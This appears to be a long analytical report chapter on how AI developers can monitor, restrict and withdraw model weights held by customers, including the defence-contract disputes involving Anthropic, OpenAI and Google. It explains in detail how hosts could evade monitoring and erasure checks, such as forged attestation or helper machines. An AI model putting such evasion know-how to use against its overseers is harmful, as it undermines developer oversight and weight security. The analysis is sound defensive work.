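**Aggregate counts.** The machine could report each day how many requests it handled and how many its classifier flagged in each category, without including any text. These totals can give the developer a reason to ask for a log to be opened, which it would not have if it saw nothing.

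Totals of flagged requests are a poor way to find a single dangerous one. Suppose a site handles 100,000 requests a day, the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones, and one request in a million is dangerous. The site produces 1,000 false alarms for every dangerous request. On its own service, the developer could look through the flagged requests and find the dangerous one, but here it receives only the daily total, which rises from about 100 to 101 on a day with a dangerous request.

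Totals are better at finding campaigns, especially when the developer combines them across sites. If each of *n* sites averages *m* false alarms a day, and a campaign adds *c* more at each, the increase in standard deviations is roughly

*z* = *c* × √(*n* / *m*)

If each site produces 100 false alarms a day, five extra at one site give a *z* of 0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance. Pooled across 20 sites with the same increase, *z* rises to 2.2, and to 5.9 if the increase lasts a week. Pooling therefore restores some of the developer's lost ability to compare customers. It works only if the sites are similar and report promptly, and an offline site may not report until a courier visits.

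**Customer reports and audits.** The customer can review its own logs and report violations, and an auditor bound by confidentiality can check the review. A bank, for example, has good reason to look for employees who use the model to commit fraud, since both it and the developer want to prevent that. If the bank's management is responsible for the misuse, the developer can put little trust in the bank's reports.

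| Control | Who can switch it off | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer, or a customer it allows to train the model further | A changed fingerprint of the weights, or new answers to a fixed set of test questions |
| Classifier in the image | Developer, or anyone who can approve a different image | A refused key request, or an unknown image in the key store's records |
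| Rate limit | The same people, and anyone who can reset the counter | Totals above the limit |
| Sealed log | Customer, by deleting it | Gaps in the numbering of entries |
| Aggregate counts | Customer, by not sending them | A missed report, or totals that don't match the log |
| Customer reports and audits | Customer | A late report or a cancelled visit |

The first three controls can prevent misuse, while the other three work only if someone acts on what is found. A developer could reasonably require all six from a commercial customer. A defence ministry has more power to refuse them and may see them as interference.

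### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work. It accesses them through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

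In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal weapons that operate without human control and on surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run such weapons, and that surveillance law predated what AI can do with data about Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain risk designation on 3 March.

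The department's justification relied partly on what Anthropic might do to a model already in service. A memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. Anthropic denies ever asking for such a role.

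Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company has no continuing access to models on the department's systems, can't operate or read the classifiers and monitoring tools there, and can influence a model "only prior to operational deployment". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it could not see prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov does include a safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't block anything.

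This was a strong defence against the charge of sabotage, but it also meant Anthropic couldn't tell whether the department was obeying the two bans. It had to rely on what people told it, and even asking questions was risky. Michael held it against the company that one of its executives had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a particular operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

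### Two courts, two statutes

On 27 August the California court decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour. It held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. It also held that the statute Hegseth used was about sabotage by an adversary, which nobody had shown.

Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person" and does not require hostile intent. The majority found that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access afterwards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk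 Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once deployed. But the court also gave weight to the possibility of future updates.

The part of the ruling that matters most for other developers is the court's use of Claude's refusals. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and accepted the department's concern that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The California court had treated the CDC's trouble with refusals as a minor problem that Anthropic had resolved.

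Trained refusals survive better than any other control on a network the developer can't reach. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, they can also be grounds for excluding the developer from defence work. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

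### OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War on the day Trump acted against Anthropic. The agreement lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) criticises other developers for weakening their technical safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies.

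OpenAI promises to provide its models to the department only through the cloud, where it runs the safety software itself. One reason it gives is that it can run and update classifiers there, which it says lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. The other is that cloud deployment keeps the models off "edge devices", computers in the field such as those aboard a drone, which OpenAI believes a fully autonomous weapon would need. OpenAI engineers with security clearances will work with the government, and its safety researchers will be "in the loop".

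If OpenAI has described the arrangement accurately, it can enforce its rules far better than Anthropic could. But keeping the model out of a drone doesn't prevent someone from using it earlier, for example to help choose targets. A classifier may also be unable to tell lawful surveillance from unlawful, because a request to summarise phone records looks the same with or without a warrant. OpenAI hasn't explained whether its staff can read classified prompts or only see what the classifiers flag.

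The contract also gives the department considerable freedom. It permits "all lawful purposes", and its ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says that the contract locks in today's rules, so a later change in policy wouldn't loosen it. In the published extract, however, the reference to the main weapons directive is dated, but the general reference to department policy is not.

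On 2 March OpenAI added wording that bans deliberate domestic surveillance, including through commercially bought personal data. It also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. It did not mention being able to switch the model off immediately, though a company that runs the safety software presumably could.

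The promise covers only this agreement. OpenAI's o3 model was already running on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, a Department of Energy laboratory, and OpenAI has not said whether it can run or update classifiers there.

### Google's classified contract

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The contract is not public, and nearly everything known about its terms comes from The Information, a technology news site. One clause, as Tom's Hardware reports it, advises against using Gemini for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions (eWeek, *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*).

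Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Its standard air-gapped terms already let customers request such changes where the service permits them, but the reported contract seems to oblige Google to help. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards.

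More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive about military work. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that the contract relied on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google kept some choice over which projects it joined. In February, after an internal ethics review, it had left a Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. A developer can refuse to build a particular product, but refusing doesn't help it see how a customer is using a general model it has already supplied.

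| | Anthropic (Claude Gov) | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it monitor use? | No | Yes, through its own classifiers | Not disclosed |
| Can it alter the safeguards? | Only by supplying a new model | Yes | Must help change them at the government's request |
| Can it stop the model? | No | Can end the contract; technical means not disclosed | No right to veto lawful decisions; technical means not disclosed |
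| Evidence | Court findings on evidence the government didn't rebut | Company statement and a contract extract | Press reports of an unpublished contract |

The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, the company with the least control, which had a legal interest in proving how little it could do. OpenAI had a commercial interest in describing its safeguards as strong, and no court has tested that description.

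### The argument over a vendor's veto

Hegseth argued mainly that elected leaders and their appointees, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. The case for this is better than some of his language about Anthropic suggests. An officer in combat can't wait while a company decides whether an operation fits its policy, and voters have no say over who runs Anthropic as they do over who is president. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold, alter or place conditions on important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Other firms have accepted this position, at least in their contracts. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to similar terms.

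Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. It claimed only the right to decide what it would sell and for which uses. That is an ordinary commercial right, though the department depended on Claude so much that a refusal would be disruptive. Anthropic's objection to "all lawful uses" is strongest on surveillance, because a promise to obey the law adds little protection if the law doesn't yet restrict what AI makes possible.

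MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a filing in which 17 former officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, defend Anthropic on national security grounds. They argue that developers will stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

Much of this argument is about who writes the rules. Whether anyone outside the department can check that it follows them is a separate problem. Giving Anthropic everything it wanted in the contract would not have solved it, since the two bans were in force for months on networks the company could not see into. Conversely, a government could reject any vendor veto and still let somebody verify that it keeps to the uses it has agreed to.

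Sealed logs might make this possible. The department could hold one share of the key, and its inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, could hold the other. The developer would receive only yearly totals and a statement of whether the inspector had found violations. It could not interrupt an operation, so the objection to a vendor's veto would not apply. The developer would have to trust the inspector, whom a president can dismiss, but it would still have better evidence than Anthropic had.

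## Withdrawing the weights and checking that they are gone

The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic led it to withdraw Claude. In October 2026 the department announced that it had stopped using the model, but it did not say what had happened to the weight files.

A developer that withdraws a model may want to stop it from running, make every stored copy unreadable, or prove that nobody has kept a readable copy. Stopping the model is easiest. At a connected site, the developer can do this alone and see the heartbeat signal stop. Making stored copies unreadable requires destroying every copy of the decryption key, including any on servers the host administers. Proving that no readable copy exists is harder still, because a copy could be on a drive anywhere, and testing the host's server wouldn't find it.

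### The procedure in order

1. *Refuse new keys.* The developer removes the site from the key-release policy. This comes first because the host could otherwise restart the model and get the key again.
2. *End the heartbeat or lease.* Refusing keys doesn't stop a model that is already running. In an emergency, the developer stops answering the heartbeat. At the planned end of a contract, it can time the last lease to expire on the final day.
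3. *Power down.* Staff save the signed logs and then cut the power, which clears the readable weights from GPU memory. Pausing the service is not enough. After a lost heartbeat, for example, Google Cloud lets Gemini's confidential virtual machines (CVMs) start again when the heartbeat returns.
4. *Destroy the keys.* The developer deletes the model key from its key store and from all backups of that store. The customer does the same for any store it runs. This is much simpler if each site has its own key, because destroying a shared key would prevent other sites from restarting.
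5. *Sanitise the drives.* Technicians erase or destroy every drive that has held the model or the CVM's disk images.
6. *Account for backups and fine-tuned versions.* Copies may be on tape or in a second building. A fine-tuned version is a separate file, possibly under a separate key, and it is nearly as valuable to a thief as the original.
7. *Recover or inspect the hardware.* The developer collects its security module and any servers it owns. If the customer owns the server, the developer's staff compare its serial numbers and seals with the record made at delivery.
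8. *Obtain a certificate.* A named person at the site signs a statement listing each drive, how and when it was erased, and who checked the result.

If the developer suspects theft, its staff should remove the drives, seal them and keep them for an investigator before sanitising them, because sanitising would destroy evidence.

### Destroying a key instead of a terabyte

Overwriting a file on a solid-state drive doesn't reliably remove it. The drive has spare memory cells and moves data among them, so old data can survive where ordinary commands don't reach. Cryptographic erasure avoids this problem. If the drive holds only ciphertext, destroying the 32-byte key makes a one-terabyte model unreadable wherever its pieces are.

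The usual American reference on erasing drives is Special Publication 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its second revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), defines sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". Clearing a drive prevents recovery with simple tools, while purging it should prevent recovery in a laboratory. Cryptographic erasure can count as purging. The strictest method is to destroy the drive physically. For the weights of a leading model, a developer should require at least purging, and shredding the drives as well costs little by comparison.

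The revision leaves most technical instructions to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, but keeps its own guidance on cryptographic erasure. That guidance now covers how to destroy the keys, following ISO/IEC 19790, and clarifies when keys managed outside the drive are "potentially acceptable" (NIST, 2025).

That caution applies to closed weights because in NVIDIA's design the model key comes from a separate key store. No command to the drive can erase any backups of that store or copies its administrators may have made. A developer can reduce the risk by using drives that also encrypt everything under an internal key. The drives in Google's connected Gemini server are FIPS-certified, which suggests that they do this. With such drives, a technician could tell each drive to replace its internal key, and the developer could destroy the model key.

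Backups of the key store contain the model key only in encrypted form, so destroying the wrapping key that encrypts it makes every backup useless, including any that staff have forgotten. But the operator can't destroy a wrapping key that also protects other customers' keys, so the developer should ask for its own before the weights arrive.

Destroying the model key does not withdraw the weights if somebody has already copied the key or if the host already has the weights in readable form. For example, a host that used a forged attestation report to get the key in March can still decrypt the weights file after the developer destroys its own copy of the key in June.

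An honest host can also end up with readable weights by accident. If the inference server crashes, it may write the contents of its memory to a file on an unencrypted drive so that engineers can find the fault. Destroying the model key does not make that file unreadable. The erasure-software company BitRaser says cryptographic erasure is suitable only if all the sensitive data on a device was encrypted. A developer can prevent this accident by disabling these crash files in the guest image.

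Someone also has to check the erasure. Connolly, in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, written for the erasure company Blancco, separates verification from validation. Roughly, verification confirms that the erasing command finished properly, and validation is a judgement about whether the data is out of reach. A drive can report that the command succeeded, but validation requires knowing where the weights and keys have been, and the host usually knows this better than the developer.

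### What a proof of erasure can show

A proof of secure erasure provides stronger evidence than a drive's own report. In this protocol, a verifier tests whether a device has overwritten its memory. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces the first software-based version to Perito and Tsudik's *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010).

The idea is to leave no room for the old data. The verifier sends random data that exactly fills the device's writable memory, waits until it has sent everything, and asks for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that secretly keeps *k* bits of old data has to discard about *k* bits of the new data and guess them later. Its chance of guessing correctly is at most

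2<sup>−*k*</sup>

For a 32-byte key, *k* is 256, so the chance is negligible. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) states the condition for success more formally. At some point in the protocol, the verifier and the device must hold identical data equal in size to the device's entire writable memory.

Perito and Tsudik had small devices in mind, and a model server is much larger. Google's connected server has about 125 terabytes of drives and 3 terabytes of ordinary and GPU memory. Sending 128 terabytes at 1 gigabit per second would take

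(128 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 8) / 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 1.02 million seconds

or nearly 12 days, and reading the data back would take as long again. The server also has 100-gigabit network ports. A verifier connected directly to one could send the data in just under three hours, if the drives could keep up.

*One-Time Computable Self-Erasing Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011) reduces the amount of data the verifier sends. The verifier sends a short random number, which the device uses to calculate a table that should fill its memory. The verifier then asks for a few entries, with a deadline too short for a device that hasn't stored the table to calculate them. The work of building the table grows with the square of the memory, so a server with a million times the memory of a small sensor would need a trillion times the work. This makes the method impractical for a model server.

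Both methods cover only the memory that the verifier knows about. The spare cells in a solid-state drive may be out of reach, and a 32-byte key would fit in the memory of a network card or the baseboard management controller.

A device can also easily defeat these protocols by having another machine store the random data and return it, while the device itself keeps the weights, as Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. Most designers therefore assume that the device is cut off from all others during the test.

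Bursuc and colleagues' own three protocols relax this assumption by allowing the device a helper, provided that communication between them is relatively slow. This could work against a helper in another city, but a hostile host can put a second server in the same rack and connect the two with a very fast cable. To prevent this, the developer's staff would have to disconnect every other cable or take the server away. Staff who can do that can also remove the drives and shred them.

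### No protocol can rule out an earlier copy

Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only one device at one time. Suppose a host copies the readable weights to a portable drive, then runs the erasure protocol honestly on the server. It sends the same messages as a host that kept no copy, so it passes any test that an honest host would pass. A longer random number or a stricter deadline doesn't help, because the test doesn't involve the portable drive.

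The argument depends on the fact that copying ordinary data doesn't change the original. In *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020), Broadbent and Islam describe a way to encrypt a message in quantum states, which, unlike ordinary data, nobody can copy perfectly. The recipient can prove that it has deleted the ciphertext, and afterwards can't read the message even if it gets the key. But GPUs can't compute with weights in this form, and once the recipient has decrypted a message into ordinary data, it can copy that data freely.

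The developer therefore has to rely on evidence of how the weights were protected during the contract. If the weights and the key were only ever readable inside the CVM, and its protection held for the whole contract, there is no earlier copy to find. Withdrawal can't make up for a failure of that protection. If the developer accepted attestation reports from vulnerable processors in the first year, a careful inspection in the third year can't rule out that the weights were copied.

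### The deletion duties in Google's terms

When a customer stops using the service, Google Cloud's air-gapped terms require it to stop using all Google's models and delete them from its hardware and any other system it can access. When their order ends, government customers must delete or destroy any models they received.

The duty to delete covers fine-tuned versions of Google's models, even though customers used their own data to tune them. Customers have a better claim to adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that they train on their own data. Google doesn't claim ownership of adapters, except for any part that contains its existing intellectual property.

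Customers may make a reasonable number of backup copies of licensed software, which can include some fine-tuned models they have exported. They must delete all of these copies when the agreement ends. They aren't allowed to download Gemini, so they shouldn't have any backups of it.

The terms don't set a deadline in days, name a deletion method such as purging, or require a certificate. They explicitly apply the main agreement's "Reporting Verification" provisions to the customer's security duties but not to deletion. Google may have stronger rights in the main agreement. For Gemini, Google's own operators can delete the weights.

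Google can require a customer to delete a fine-tuned model, but it may not be allowed to open the file to check what it is, because its promise not to access such models continues after the contract ends. An independent inspector working for both sides could solve this.

A stronger clause would name NIST's purge level, set a deadline, and list the backups and fine-tuned versions. It would also let the developer's staff inspect the site after the subscription ends, when the customer has the least reason to let them in.

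### Withdrawals in practice

The most complete physical withdrawal happens when Cirrascale replaces a Gemini server that is never online. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the old server is "purged, all the data gone, guaranteed it's gone". Driggers didn't explain who purges the server or whether the process meets NIST's definition of "purge", and VentureBeat reported no outside check. Even a careful inspection of the returned server might not reveal whether somebody extracted its keys while it was away.

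Removing Claude from US defence systems was a much larger and slower task. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes an order of 6 March 2026 that gave the armed forces 180 days, until about 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Contractors had to stop using them for defence work within the same period. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no alternative.

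Claude was part of Maven, a platform that the software company Palantir runs to organise military intelligence. Under Secretary Emil Michael explained the long deadline by saying, "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop" (The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*). The developer of a model this deeply embedded can't expect an orderly withdrawal within a week, whatever its lease allows.

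The department missed its deadline. On 10 September Michael estimated that it had moved about 90 percent of the work to other models and said that all the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". But several people familiar with the matter said the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. They also described it as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. MyJoyOnline reprinted the BBC's report as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

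The department gave MeriTalk the same statement for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The department appears to be the only body that has confirmed the removal. Anthropic had no access to the models on the department's systems, so it couldn't check for itself.

Nobody involved seems to have said publicly whether the weights still exist on those systems. The department reached Claude through partners' platforms, so the weights may have been on servers the partners ran. In that case, a partner could have disconnected the department and kept the weights, which might be proper if its contract with Anthropic allowed it. The end of the department's use therefore doesn't show that anyone deleted them.

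**Claude Fable 5.** Anthropic suspended Fable 5 much faster, in June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. GitHub, Microsoft's software-development platform, had begun offering Fable 5 only three days earlier. The letter containing the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to do so.

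The suspension reached partner clouds. AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's outage-tracking page, *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), times the notice at 01:26 UTC (9:26 pm Eastern), about four hours after the letter arrived. AWS may have cut off access before posting the notice. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 the same day across Copilot, its coding assistant. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry presumably suspended access too, since The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic later promised to restore it there and on AWS.

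Anthropic had to ask AWS for help because it can't log in to the accounts that serve its models there. AWS cooperated, and any customer could confirm the result by trying to use the model. The case would have been much harder if the host had refused.

Revoking access doesn't require deleting the weights, and AWS's notice didn't mention deletion. The government lifted the order on 30 June, service resumed on 1 July, and Classmethod tested the model on AWS that day (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). AWS may have kept the weights throughout the suspension, but the quick return doesn't prove it, because Anthropic could have delivered a new copy within hours.

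| Withdrawal | What stopped | Who confirmed it | Public evidence that the stored weights are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrascale's server swap | The old server | Cirrascale, describing its own service | The company's assurance |
| Claude in US defence systems | The department's use | The department | None |
| Fable 5 on AWS | Customers' access | AWS, and any customer who tried it | None, and deletion was probably not the aim |

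### One withdrawal at three sites

Suppose a developer decides at noon on a Monday to withdraw a model from three customers. A connected hospital has a 30-minute heartbeat. A mine and a private laboratory are both offline, and each has four days left on its current lease and a spare three-day lease in the developer's security module. The developer doesn't know which customers are honest. The hospital and the mine are, but the laboratory stole the model key a year ago using a forged attestation report and has a readable copy of the weights on another server.

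At the hospital, the developer stops answering the heartbeat, and the model shuts down by 12:30. The key store's records show key releases only at approved restarts. Technicians purge the drives on Wednesday while a member of the developer's staff watches. Some doubt remains about what happened before Monday, but the developer has a continuous record of the machine to examine.

The mine's server is offline, so the developer telephones the manager, who switches the server off at one o'clock. If the manager had ignored the call, the model could have run for up to seven more days. Until a courier arrives on Thursday, the developer has only the manager's word that the server is off. The courier collects the security module and finds that its counter matches the numbered logs. The drives' reports and the seals are also in order.

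The laboratory's manager takes the same call and also switches the server off at one o'clock. Running it for another week would gain the laboratory little and would show on the counter. The courier finds a matching counter, clean drives and intact seals, and the manager signs the certificate while the copy on the other server keeps running.

| | Connected and honest | Offline and honest | Offline and hostile |
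|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | 30 minutes | One hour by telephone, or up to 7 days without cooperation | One hour for the official server; never for the stolen copy |
| Evidence on Monday | The heartbeat's end and the key store's records | The manager's word | The manager's word |
| Evidence after a visit | Witnessed purge, certificate | Counter, logs, seals, purged drives, certificate | The same as at the honest site |
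| Remaining doubt | A copy made earlier despite continuous checks | A copy made earlier, during long periods without outside checks | The same, as far as the developer can tell |

A clean inspection therefore changes the developer's estimate very little. Suppose it thought beforehand that an offline site had a 5 percent chance of holding a stolen copy. Honest sites pass the inspection 98 percent of the time, because a few lose a drive or a form, and sites with a stolen copy pass 80 percent of the time. After a clean inspection, the chance of a stolen copy is

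(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 4.1%

These numbers are invented, and a careful thief might pass as often as an honest site, in which case a pass would leave the chance of a stolen copy at 5 percent. A failed inspection is more informative. With the invented numbers, it raises that chance to about 34 percent, which is a good reason to investigate and withhold the next model. Inspections are worth the expense mainly because they can catch careless hosts and find forgotten copies at honest ones.
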